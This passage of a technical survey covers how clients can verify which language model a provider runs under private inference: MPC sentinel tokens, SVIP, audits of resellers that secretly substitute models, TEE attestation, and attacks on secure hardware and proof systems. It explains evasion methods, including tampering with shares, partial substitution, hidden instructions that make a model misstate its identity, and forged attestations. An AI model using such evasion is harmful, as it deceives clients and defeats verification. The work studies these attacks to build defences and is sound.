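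A single server can also evade the noise check if it knows the second trained layer. This layer is linear and reduces 2,048 numbers to 100 scores, so many changes to a hidden state alter the logits but leave all 100 scores the same. The server can add such a change to its share of the last hidden state to make a token of its choice more likely. A maliciously secure protocol would stop this, but SIGMA assumes that both parties follow the protocol. The experiments on protocol 2 tested it only with honest servers.

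### Timings with SIGMA

Pal and colleagues timed SIGMA on Llama-2-7B with a 131-token prompt that included three sentinels. They compared SIGMA with zkLLM, the zero-knowledge proof system described earlier, on the same type of GPU with a 128-token prompt. The times are in seconds.

| Tokens in the reply | SIGMA, local network | zkLLM, proving | Checking protocol 2 | Checking zkLLM's proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
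| 1 | 22.1 | 369.7 | 0.17 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 227.7 | 3,889.3 | 1.87 | 11.80 |
| 100 | 2,260.0 | 35,860.1 | 18.27 | 117.30 |

SIGMA is about 16 times as fast in this comparison, but the 22 seconds appear to leave out preparation. Before each run, a trusted dealer must send the servers random keys. For Llama-2-7B, Gupta and colleagues report 255 GB of keys, which take 20 seconds to generate and 217 seconds to transfer on a fast local network. Adding the 23 seconds they measured for the run itself brings the total to about 260 seconds per token, which removes most of the advantage over zkLLM. The dealer can send the keys in advance, but a 100-token reply needs about 25 TB of keys.

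The figure for a long-distance network is harder to believe. Pal and colleagues report 22.2 seconds at 305 megabits per second, but SIGMA exchanges 12 GB per run, and such a connection can carry less than 1 GB in that time. Gupta and colleagues measured 5.72 minutes under the same network conditions, almost as long as zkLLM takes.

Other proof systems, including FlashProve, have also overtaken zkLLM since Pal and colleagues made the comparison. Solberg's system, Sable, proves a 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM. A client that only wants to know which model ran no longer has a reason to choose SIGMA for its speed. These proof systems, however, require the provider to see the prompt. For a client that already uses private inference, the relevant overhead is the small amount that hidden tokens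 add.

### What the servers and other parties must be trusted with

Both protocols need a trusted cache, and protocol 2 also needs a trusted party to train its two extra layers. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can check the cache by recomputing it.

Adapting the protocols to secret weights would be much harder. The servers return full logits or hidden states for every position, and with enough logits a client can work out the model's last layer up to a linear transformation. In protocol 2, the client also needs that layer to compute the sentinels' logits.

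Under MPC, the protocols also require that the servers do not all collude. Pal and colleagues consider three cases:

- At least one server is honest. They argue that it would notice if another server used the wrong model but might have no incentive to report it, so the client benefits from a check of its own.
- All servers are dishonest, but at least one refuses to pool its shares with the others. The prompt stays secret, and the hidden tokens can still expose a swap.
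- All servers collude. They can read the prompt, find the sentinels and run the agreed model only on those.

The first case is too optimistic for semi-honest protocols such as SIGMA, because a server can change its share of a value without the other noticing. A lone cheater still cannot substitute a smaller model, since the other server would keep running the agreed one and the combined result would be meaningless. The servers can save money only if both agree to run the smaller model, but then they could also agree to pool their shares and read the prompt. The check therefore helps most against servers that are willing to cheat the client but unwilling to read the prompt. Servers might behave this way if, for example, reading prompts is a crime and swapping models is only a breach of contract.

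A single malicious server might also find the sentinels. SIGMA's privacy proof covers only servers that follow the protocol, and Chen and colleagues' attacks show that a server that deviates from other semi-honest protocols can steal the input.

### Checking every multiplication instead

Stronger checks are possible when the weights are public. Gupta, Katz and Miers designed a protocol for two servers that may be malicious but do not collude. The client verifies the result with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. They report that their protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA.

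*Maverick* needs only one server, which does the matrix multiplications. The client does everything else and checks the server's results with a version of the Freivalds test described earlier. An error-correcting code first spreads any mistake over many entries of the result, so the client can save work by examining only a few random entries. The check is as likely to catch a mistake at the last position as one anywhere else. The client hides the prompt by adding a random mask to each input and removing the mask's effect from the result. This takes a round of communication for every multiplication, so the private mode needs a connection with very little delay.

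Maliciously secure MPC would also prevent servers from skipping positions or altering shares. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that Mosformer, a maliciously secure system for transformers, runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as leading semi-honest systems, not counting preparation time. Both models are far smaller than Llama-2-7B.

Hidden tokens are easier than these methods to add to an existing private inference system, but they have not been proven secure against servers that tamper cleverly. Checks of this kind have failed before. According to *Maverick*, VERITAS protected encrypted computations by adding authentication data to the inputs before encryption, and cryptanalysts later attacked its main encodings.

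### SVIP: checking hidden states without encryption

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) checks a model's hidden states without hiding the prompt. A trusted platform gives the client a secret and the provider an encoded version of it. The provider runs the model on the prompt, combines the hidden states with the encoded secret, and compresses the result to about 4 kB. The client uses the prompt and the secret to compute the value expected from the agreed model, and accepts if the provider's data gives a value close enough to it. When the protocol used no secret, an attack that ran no language model passed the check 99.9% of the time.

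Sun and colleagues tested five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters against substitutes with at most 7 billion. A single check wrongly flagged an honest provider in 3.0% to 4.4% of cases and missed a substitute in at most 2.4%. Combining the results of about 30 prompts makes both errors very rare. The check takes less than 0.01 seconds per prompt.

After several hundred prompts under one secret, a provider can train a small adapter that makes a cheaper model's hidden states pass the check. Sun and colleagues therefore replace the secret every 400 to 600 prompts. A provider that poses as a client and collects enough secrets can also learn to decode new ones, so the platform has to retrain the whole system after about 80 to 120 million prompts. Repeated use doesn't weaken Pal and colleagues' sentinels in this way, because the client picks new ones for every run and encryption hides them.

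SVIP is also less sensitive than logit fingerprints, at least in the published tests. Those tests cover much smaller substitutes but not rounded or retrained copies of the agreed model. *DiFR* reports that a simpler fingerprint, a random projection of the hidden states, detects 4-bit rounding almost perfectly from two output tokens. Unlike an SVIP client, that verifier needs a trusted copy of the model to compare with.

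SVIP's compressed data depends only on the prompt, so a provider could run the agreed model on the prompt and let a cheaper one write the reply. Pal and colleagues avoid this by placing new sentinels in every run, including those that generate the reply.

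## Audits of commercial model services

In most experiments so far, the researchers made the substitutions themselves. Evidence that paying customers receive the wrong model comes from ordinary commercial services, where the provider can read every prompt. Since 2024, auditors have found many services that do not behave like the model they advertise, often using only a few hundred questions. They have also found that such tests can easily flag an honest provider by mistake.

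None of these audits covers a deployed MPC service. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) review earlier audits in *What the Middleman Delivers* and mention none that does. The studies therefore do not show how often providers substitute another model in private inference.

### The first audit of Llama services

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one company. Nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models through these endpoints. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the genuine models themselves and compare the answers.

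They used a two-sample test, which estimates whether two collections of texts could come from the same source. For one set of prompts, the tester sends 25 text fragments to the service and to the genuine model and collects about ten continuations of each from both. Let S be the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. The test computes

D = S(service, service) + S(genuine, genuine) − 2 · S(service, genuine).

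If both sets of answers come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. If two genuine answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service at 20, and one of each at 12, then D is 20 + 12 − 24 = 8, because the service's answers vary less than the genuine model's. To find out whether chance could produce such a value, the tester computes D for many pairs of sets that both come from the genuine model.

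The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, or 35%, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues compared every service with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the model, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo is, although its unusually uniform answers could also come from different settings. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the research before publication.)

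### Substitutions that escaped the early tests

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues looked for ways a dishonest provider could avoid detection. The simplest is to round the model's weights to 8 bits. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish text by four original models from text by their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right 48% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers recognise entirely different models about 98% of the time. Exam questions barely separated the two versions either, since Llama-3-70B answered 78.2% of the questions in a widely used test correctly and its 8-bit version answered 77.8%.

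A provider can use a substitute model for only some requests. When an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model produced 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test reported a substitution about 5% of the time, as often as it would for an honest provider. With smaller models, the test usually failed to detect the 8-bit version even when that version produced every answer.

A provider that recognises test questions can answer them with the genuine model. Public benchmarks are easy to recognise, and so is the question "What model are you?". A provider doesn't need the genuine model to answer that question, because one line of hidden instructions can make most models give a false name.

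Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method reliably exposes a determined provider, and they recommend hardware attestation. The 8-bit result is less of a concern for an ordinary customer, since a model with almost the same exam scores is probably almost as useful. It matters more when a certificate covers the exact weights, because changing even one weight can invalidate a fairness test.

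### Comparing ranks

Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test to catch such mixtures too. For each of 100 everyday prompts, the tester requests one answer from the service and generates 100 with its own copy of the model. The tester then scores every answer by how highly that copy ranks the chosen tokens, and notes where the service's answer falls among the 100. If the service runs the same model, every position is equally likely, so the positions for the 100 prompts should spread evenly. If they cluster, the service's answers come from a different distribution.

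In the experiments, this test was usually better than Gao and colleagues' at detecting 4-bit rounding, hidden instructions and retraining. It failed to detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, flagging them about as often as an unchanged model. When applied to commercial services, it flagged Llama-3.2-3B at both providers tested, in 96% and 99% of trials, but the Mistral and Gemma services passed.

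### KBF step by step

Both tests become unreliable when an honest provider uses different settings from the tester. Fang and colleagues therefore looked for answers that stay the same across settings but differ between models. Their test, KBF, finds them among obscure facts in four steps:

1. The auditor asks the genuine service to list obscure facts with numerical values and turns them into short questions.
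2. It repeats each question with different instructions and settings, and keeps only those that always get the same answer, right or wrong.
3. It asks the remaining questions again to measure how often the genuine model contradicts its earlier answers. Because this is only a sample, it uses the upper end of a 99% confidence interval as the permitted error rate.
4. It puts the same questions to the reseller and counts the mismatches. The reseller fails if a service with the permitted error rate would produce that many less than 5% of the time.

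The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 224 questions, and the genuine model gave inconsistent answers to three of them (1.3%). The upper confidence limit for that rate is 4.4%, so a reseller fails if it gives 16 or more mismatches. One reseller failed with about 30 mismatches (13.4%), and another passed with about 12 (5.4%).

In a trial with four models, each repeated its own answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave the same answers only 44% to 79% of the time. A complete substitution therefore usually produces far more mismatches than the test allows, which explains why KBF detected all 155 substitutions in the earlier experiment. The 16 unchanged models in that experiment passed, as did another 28 unchanged models in September 2026. With no false alarms in these 44 trials, the false-alarm rate is probably below 7%.

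Partial substitution is harder to detect. The earlier figure, a 95% chance of detection when 15% of requests go to a substitute, is the best result among eight pairs of models. For other cheap substitutes, the provider had to divert up to 34% of requests before the chance of detection reached 95%. For substitutes of similar quality, it had to divert up to 55%.

### Finding a few odd answers among many

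*API-TAIL* is designed to detect partial substitution. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is. An honest provider that uses a higher temperature makes all answers somewhat more surprising, while a provider that diverts one request in ten to another model makes a few answers much more surprising. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the batch looks normal on average, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.

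The auditor sets the threshold by running its own copy of the model with 16 to 19 combinations of settings that an honest provider might use. A service fails if more than five to eight of 200 answers stand out, with the limit depending on the model and the type of request. At a 10% substitution rate, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, so a substantial share of those must stand out for the service to fail.

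The evaluation covered two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The test flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. All three exceptions involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same size. One company's version of that model went almost undetected in long answers, even when it replaced a quarter of them and the auditor sent 400 requests.

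Nobody outside the companies knows for certain that the 26 endpoints run the advertised models. The researchers chose them from the providers' documentation and a short check that they applied the temperature setting. The low alarm rate makes crude substitution unlikely, but some endpoints could be running a closely related model that the test misses.

### Resellers that misstate their model

Most of the field studies from 2026 examine resellers, which forward a customer's request to a model and return the answer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three of these resellers with LLMmap, a tool that guesses which model wrote a set of answers. LLMmap's guess differed from the advertised model for 11 of the 24 endpoints.

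Some of these 11 mismatches are doubtful. In four cases, LLMmap identified a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and such a swap is unlikely to save the seller money. LLMmap also identified GPT-5 at two resellers as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but their accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's, a much smaller gap than such a swap should cause. Zhang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3% for LLMmap, but Fang and colleagues got false alarms on 5 of 16 unchanged models.

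Other cases are more convincing because two kinds of evidence agree. One reseller's version of DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled DeepSeek's cheaper non-reasoning model, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems was 39 points lower than that of the official service.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers on answers from 24 official models and applied them to ten resellers. The classifiers recognised 97% of the official GPT-5's answers, but 13% at one reseller, 35% at another and 97% at a third. One reseller also charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied.

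| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at 3 resellers | 11 resembled a different model |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 resellers | 13% to 97% of answers sold as GPT-5 looked like GPT-5 |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 endpoints on 6 platforms | 7 differed from the official service |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 9 differed for at least one model |

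These shares are not estimates for the whole market. None of the studies drew a random sample, and they used different tests and thresholds.

Low prices appear to be a warning sign, although a high price was no guarantee of a good result in any of three studies. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price, but only two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, this difference could still be chance (p = 0.07). Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern at seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed at five platforms and the more expensive version failed at one. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy, but they had data from only three resellers.

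A single audit goes out of date quickly. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, and 7 of 35 reseller-model combinations had gained or lost a flag. Resellers may have changed their models, but results close to the threshold can also change by chance.

### One model can look like several

Honest providers run the same model in different ways, so a difference from the official service does not prove fraud. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of two models, always choosing the most likely token. The complete answers never matched exactly, probably because of the small numerical differences, described earlier, between machines and software.

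Trivial formatting differences can greatly affect an audit's result. Gao and colleagues' test flagged one Mistral service in every trial. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the service left out the space at the start of each answer, and after they restored it, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

Differences in settings and default instructions cause more serious problems. Fang and colleagues tried six combinations of instructions, temperature and background documents on five unchanged models. Gao and colleagues' test raised a false alarm in 29 of the resulting 30 trials, LLMmap in 19 and KBF in none. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 1.7% for its test, IRIS, but IRIS raised a false alarm in 6 of Fang and colleagues' 30 trials. A test's reported error rate is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on services with settings its developers did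 not try.

An auditor can allow for such settings, but a more tolerant test also misses more substitutions. When *API-TAIL* raised the thresholds of the two older tests to allow for the same honest settings, neither detected a 10% substitution in the main comparison. The paper's own test also depends on a complete list of settings. Qwen's developer applies a penalty for repeated words, and if the list omitted such penalties, the test would flag the developer's own service in 27% of audits.

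A real difference may also have a cause other than a substitute model. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers tested by Zhang and colleagues, yet accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for the official service. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the right model but switched off or limited its reasoning to save money. Wu and colleagues found five resellers that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions, which would change the answers, or the reported counts could be false.

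Whether a deviation is a breach depends on the contract. Serving 4-bit weights is a substitution if the contract specifies 16-bit weights, but if it only names the model, a provider can reasonably regard rounding the weights as ordinary engineering. In 2024, only two of the nine companies in Gao and colleagues' audit disclosed optimisations that change a model's answers.

### What carries over to private inference

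Private inference hides the questions from the provider, so auditors can use all of these tests without the provider recognising them by their content. If the client also enters the whole prompt and picks each token from the model's scores itself, the provider can't add instructions or change the temperature, which removes two legitimate causes of variation in the outputs. MPC still causes numerical shifts, but the auditor can measure them in advance because the protocol specifies the arithmetic.

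Secret weights remain the main obstacle, because the rank-based test and *API-TAIL* need the weights themselves, while Gao and colleagues' test and KBF need reference answers from a trustworthy copy. An owner that controls the only copy could use the substitute model to produce those reference answers too.

KBF is the easiest of the four to combine with the earlier proposal that a regulator supply test questions with signed answers, because it needs only one recorded answer per question.

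The substitutions to look for also differ. Those that commercial tests reliably catch mostly involve a smaller model or one from another family. A maliciously secure protocol already rules out most of these, because the owner has to use the agreed architecture. It still allows other weights of the same shape, such as an earlier release or a retrained copy, and *API-TAIL* was least effective at detecting an earlier release. Retraining is sometimes easier to detect. Gao and colleagues detected a version of Llama-3 8B more than half of the time after one round of training on 1,000 texts. The sampling bound still applies to a change that affects only rare inputs.

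Running time also limits the choice of test. SIGMA takes roughly 260 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, so the 200 answers of up to 30 tokens in *API-TAIL*'s short version would take up to 18 days. KBF's answers are single numbers. If each takes four tokens, 224 questions would take a little under three days, which would be practical occasionally for a regulator but for few clients.

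## Hardware attestation and reported failures of trusted components

Secure hardware is a much faster alternative to MPC. It can hide a prompt and identify the model at close to the speed of ordinary inference, but the client has to trust the company that made the processor.

Intel and AMD sell server processors that can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor isolates the software from the rest of the machine and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's operator should see only scrambled data. When the software starts, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement, and signs this hash with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. The signed measurement is an attestation. The client compares the measurement with the expected value, then sends its prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

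Cloud services mostly protect a whole virtual machine this way, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's SGX protects single programs, and Nvidia offers a similar mode for its GPUs.

### How an attestation covers the weights

The measurement describes the software at startup, but a server loads the model's weights from disk afterwards. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference on such hardware, describes how its own service closes this gap:

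1. A public tool splits the weight files into blocks of 4 kB and builds a Merkle tree over them, which ends in a single 32-byte root hash.
2. Tinfoil puts the root hash into the startup settings of the operating system, which the processor includes in the measurement.
3. Each time the inference software reads a block from disk, the operating system checks the block against the root hash. If they do not match, the software gets an error instead of the data.

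If the attested root hash belongs to (3, −2) and the operator puts (3, −1) on the disk, the server cannot load the weights. If the operator changes the root hash too, the measurement changes and the client can reject it. A single check at startup would not be enough, because an operator who controls the disk could swap the files afterward.

Each node of the hash tree combines 128 hashes, so the tree adds only about 0.8% (1/128 + 1/128² + …) to the size of the files. Tinfoil built the tree and disk image for Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, in 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading weights from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks, but this normally happens only once, when the server starts. By comparison, computing the indexed hash of Agrawal and colleagues under MPC would take about 17 hours for a 14 GB model.

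The checks end once the weights are in GPU memory, and from then on the client relies on the GPU's own protection. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* that attackers who compromise the hardware under a model can make it give faulty and dangerous answers.

### What the client must check and whom it must trust

A valid signature is only the start. The client, or software it trusts, has to confirm that:

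- the signing key comes from the manufacturer, which has not withdrawn it;
- the processor's firmware is up to date and debug mode, which lets the operator read protected memory, is off;
- the measurement belongs to software that someone has examined;
- the root hash belongs to the agreed model;
- the attested machine is the one at the other end of the connection.

The software matters as much as the weights, because a program could load the right files and then round the numbers in them to 4 bits. Anyone can recompute a public model's root hash from the published files. If the model is secret, the root hash shows only that the model has not changed, so the client again needs a regulator's signature on the hash.

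SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways to tie an attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from showing the client a genuine server's attestation while connecting the client to a compromised machine. A client could therefore verify that a server runs the agreed model but get its answer from a machine running a different one. The flaw affects products including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

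A client that makes all these checks correctly must still trust the manufacturer, the people who examined the software, and anyone with physical access to the machine.

### Attacks on secure hardware

In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to connect to a server's memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers attacked a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted and up to date, and recovered a key that Intel's attestations depend on. With this key they could sign attestations for software that ran without any protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own.

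A provider with such a key could claim the root hash of (3, −2) while running (3, −1), and the client would see a valid attestation. One extracted key would be enough to do this on all the provider's machines, as long as Intel had not revoked it.

TEE.fail followed two attacks on older memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, which The Hacker News (2025) compares. Three more appeared in autumn 2026.

| Attack | What the researchers achieved | Access needed | Manufacturer's response |
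|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Extracted Intel SGX attestation keys | Physical, with equipment for about $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Read and changed memory protected by SGX | Physical, with equipment for under $50 | Intel: out of scope, but newer chips have a mode that helps |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Forged Intel attestations and took signing keys from an AMD-protected machine | Physical, with equipment for under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
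| DDRop (2026) | Forged Intel TDX attestations and interfered with AMD-protected machines | One brief physical visit, $159 in parts, and control of the server's software | The researchers informed Intel and AMD in advance |
| Mior (2026) | Read and changed memory protected by AMD, and forged attestations | Control of the server's software and BIOS | AMD: firmware updates |
| Skyfall (2026) | Read secrets from AMD-protected machines | Control of the server's software | AMD: microcode and firmware updates |

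#### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD do not regard the physical attacks as failures of their products. Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology does not promise to prevent such attacks, and AMD announces no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat such hardware is supposed to withstand.

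The strength of an attestation as evidence depends on who has physical access to the machine. A model company that rents servers from a large cloud provider may have no such access, so an attestation is good evidence that the company did not substitute another model. A company that owns its servers has a motive to substitute the model and the access needed to forge the attestation. This risk is highest in decentralised markets.

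Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to the way server chips encrypt memory, so replacing the software will not fix it. To protect up to 1 TB instead of 512 MB, the designers gave up safeguards that earlier chips had, and Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors through an update. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a related gap, in which the processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted but not that it is current. The researchers forged an attestation for a machine they had launched themselves, even with Intel's stricter optional integrity mode enabled.

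Clients can instead accept attestations only from particular machines in buildings they trust. Intel (2025) notes that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying those platforms' certificates, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing such checks. The client then has to trust the data centre as well as the manufacturer.

#### Attacks without a device on the memory

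Mior is harder to dismiss as out of scope. *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, although it also uses a device the attacker controls, such as a graphics card. AMD's own security model assumes that the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, may be hostile. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers could read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious virtual machine present the measurement of a harmless one. They tested only one AMD Zen 5 processor but think the two previous generations may also be affected.

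AMD dated its first fix 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers another update in December. A client that accepts attestations from machines with old firmware remains exposed.

Skyfall threatens the secrecy of the weights more than their identity. Tinfoil suggests that owners of secret models encrypt the disk and give the key only to an attested machine. The Skyfall researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, though they had altered its software to pause at a convenient moment.

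### Flaws in proof systems

Zero-knowledge proofs don't need a trusted processor, but mistakes in a proof system can also lead the client to accept a false statement. One sensitive step is the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the prover hashes its own messages to generate the random numbers the client would otherwise choose.

In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that several proof programs did this incorrectly, which let malicious users forge proofs. A typical mistake is to leave part of the public statement out of the hash. In the earlier matrix example, the outputs 10 and 9 were combined using the random number 2 into a single claim, 10 + 2·9 = 28. If the software derives the random number from the commitment and the input but not from the outputs, the provider knows that the number will be 2 whatever outputs it claims. It can return 12 and 8 instead, because 12 + 2·8 is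 also 28, and the rest of the honest proof still passes. Including the outputs in the hash prevents this, because changing them also changes the random number.

Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform usually treat the hash as a completely random function, which no real hash function is. Researchers already knew of contrived protocols that become insecure with a real hash function. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a standard protocol based on GKR, the method that extends sum-check to many layers. They built a program for which a prover can get a false result accepted even though the proof software works as designed. The program computes the hash function itself, so it can compute the supposedly random numbers in advance.

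Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but still highly contrived, and does not expect it to lead to practical attacks. For private inference, the risk depends largely on who writes the program that the proof covers. An agreed network of matrix products and ReLU steps does not need to compute a hash function, and a client could notice one. A provider that may supply its own version of the program could carry out the attack more easily, because Khovratovich and colleagues can turn any program into an equivalent one that is vulnerable to it.

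Designers can make this harder by fixing the program in advance and choosing a hash function too complex for that program to compute. Machine-checked verifiers, such as FlashProve's, protect better against programming mistakes, because nobody could prove the soundness of a verifier that left the outputs out of the hash. But a theorem that treats the hash as a random function does not rule out the 2025 attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says more generally that such proofs depend heavily on how people word the theorem, and that experts often have to check the wording by hand.

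### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They name no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect any of the commitments used to verify models.

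| Method | What its commitment rests on |
|---|---|
| Hashing the model inside MPC, with or without a secret index | Hash functions |
| Arc's one-point check | Elliptic curves |
| Joint proofs by several servers (KZG version) | Elliptic curves |
| FlashProve | Hash functions |
| Checking a random path through the network | Hash functions |
| Tinfoil's root hash | Hash functions |

The statement excludes the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. One of these standards builds signatures from ordinary hash functions, which is a reason to think that commitments based on SHA-2 or SHA-3 are safe. That reason does not extend to newer hash functions such as Poseidon2. The post-quantum standards are also meant to replace elliptic curves, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). KZG commitments rely on elliptic curves,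 so owners who follow the companies' advice to migrate would have to replace them in any case.

Even if the hash commitment is sound, anyone who could forge the regulator's signature could certify (3, −1). Intel and AMD also use elliptic-curve signatures for their attestations. Regulators could switch to post-quantum signatures fairly easily, but an attestation key is part of the hardware's security design, so clients have to wait for the manufacturer to switch.

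Breaking a commitment in 2030 would weaken stored evidence, such as Arc's receipts, because a model's owner could then open an old commitment to different weights. It would not change a prediction that a client checked in 2026. The owner can protect stored evidence by publishing a hash of the same model while the original commitment is still secure.

### What reports of failures can show

A single successful attack shows that a guarantee can fail, but not how often providers cheat this way. The researchers worked on laboratory machines and test systems. For example, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the TEE.fail team demonstrated its attack on a non-production instance of one blockchain service and a test network of another.

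Even if providers did use these attacks, incidents would be hard to count because attestation may not reveal them. In one DDRop experiment, the researchers copied a protected machine's memory and then restored the original data, and the machine's attestation status did not change. The number of published attacks also depends on which components researchers study, so a component with no reported flaws may be sound or may have received little attention.

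The reports are more informative about the cost of an attack. The parts cost $159, which is little for a provider that saves thousands of dollars a month by running a smaller model, and a forged attestation brings the chance of exposure close to zero. The $159 excludes skill and labour, but the DDRop team has published its designs and code.

### Combining defences

Using two manufacturers does not necessarily make both privacy and correctness safer. Suppose the weights are public and each of two server operators has an independent 5% chance of breaking the TEE on their own server. The table assumes that an operator who breaks a TEE tries to exploit it.

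| Arrangement | Chance that the prompt leaks | Chance that a wrong answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| One TEE | 5% | 5% |
| Two TEEs that each run the whole model, with the client comparing answers | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Semi-honest MPC between two TEEs | 0.25% to 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Maliciously secure MPC between two TEEs | 0.25% | 0.25% |

When both servers run the whole model, either one can leak the prompt, but a wrong answer is accepted only if both return it. Semi-honest MPC hides the prompt from an operator who only reads one server's memory. An operator who can also change the software may be able to steal the prompt, and can alter the answer by changing that server's share of it. Only MPC with malicious security forces an attacker to break both TEEs whether the aim is to steal the prompt or to alter the answer.

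The two failures are not independent, since TEE.fail and DDRop affected both Intel and AMD. An operator with both machines in one room could attack both, so using separate operators in separate buildings probably matters more than using separate manufacturers.

Attestation can also verify secret weights, which malicious security alone does not do. The owner's software could run in a TEE, read the weights from a disk with an attested root hash, and enter them into the MPC protocol. This would avoid the seconds or minutes that Arc's check takes for each prediction. If the owner broke the TEE, it could enter (3, −1) again, but MPC would still protect the client's prompt.

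Hidden check tokens add less to a single TEE. Pal and colleagues designed their protocols to work with any method that keeps the prompt private, including TEEs. But an operator who breaks the TEE can read the prompt and bypass the token check, just as colluding servers can under MPC. The tokens can still expose a misconfigured server or a model altered after loading, as long as the prompt stays secret.

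The soundness of a zero-knowledge proof does not depend on trusted hardware. In principle, a provider could run both the model and FlashProve's prover inside a TEE. An operator who broke the TEE would then see the prompt but still could not prove that the model gave an answer it did not give. To limit the computation, the client would request proofs for only a random sample of replies, as in the audits described earlier.
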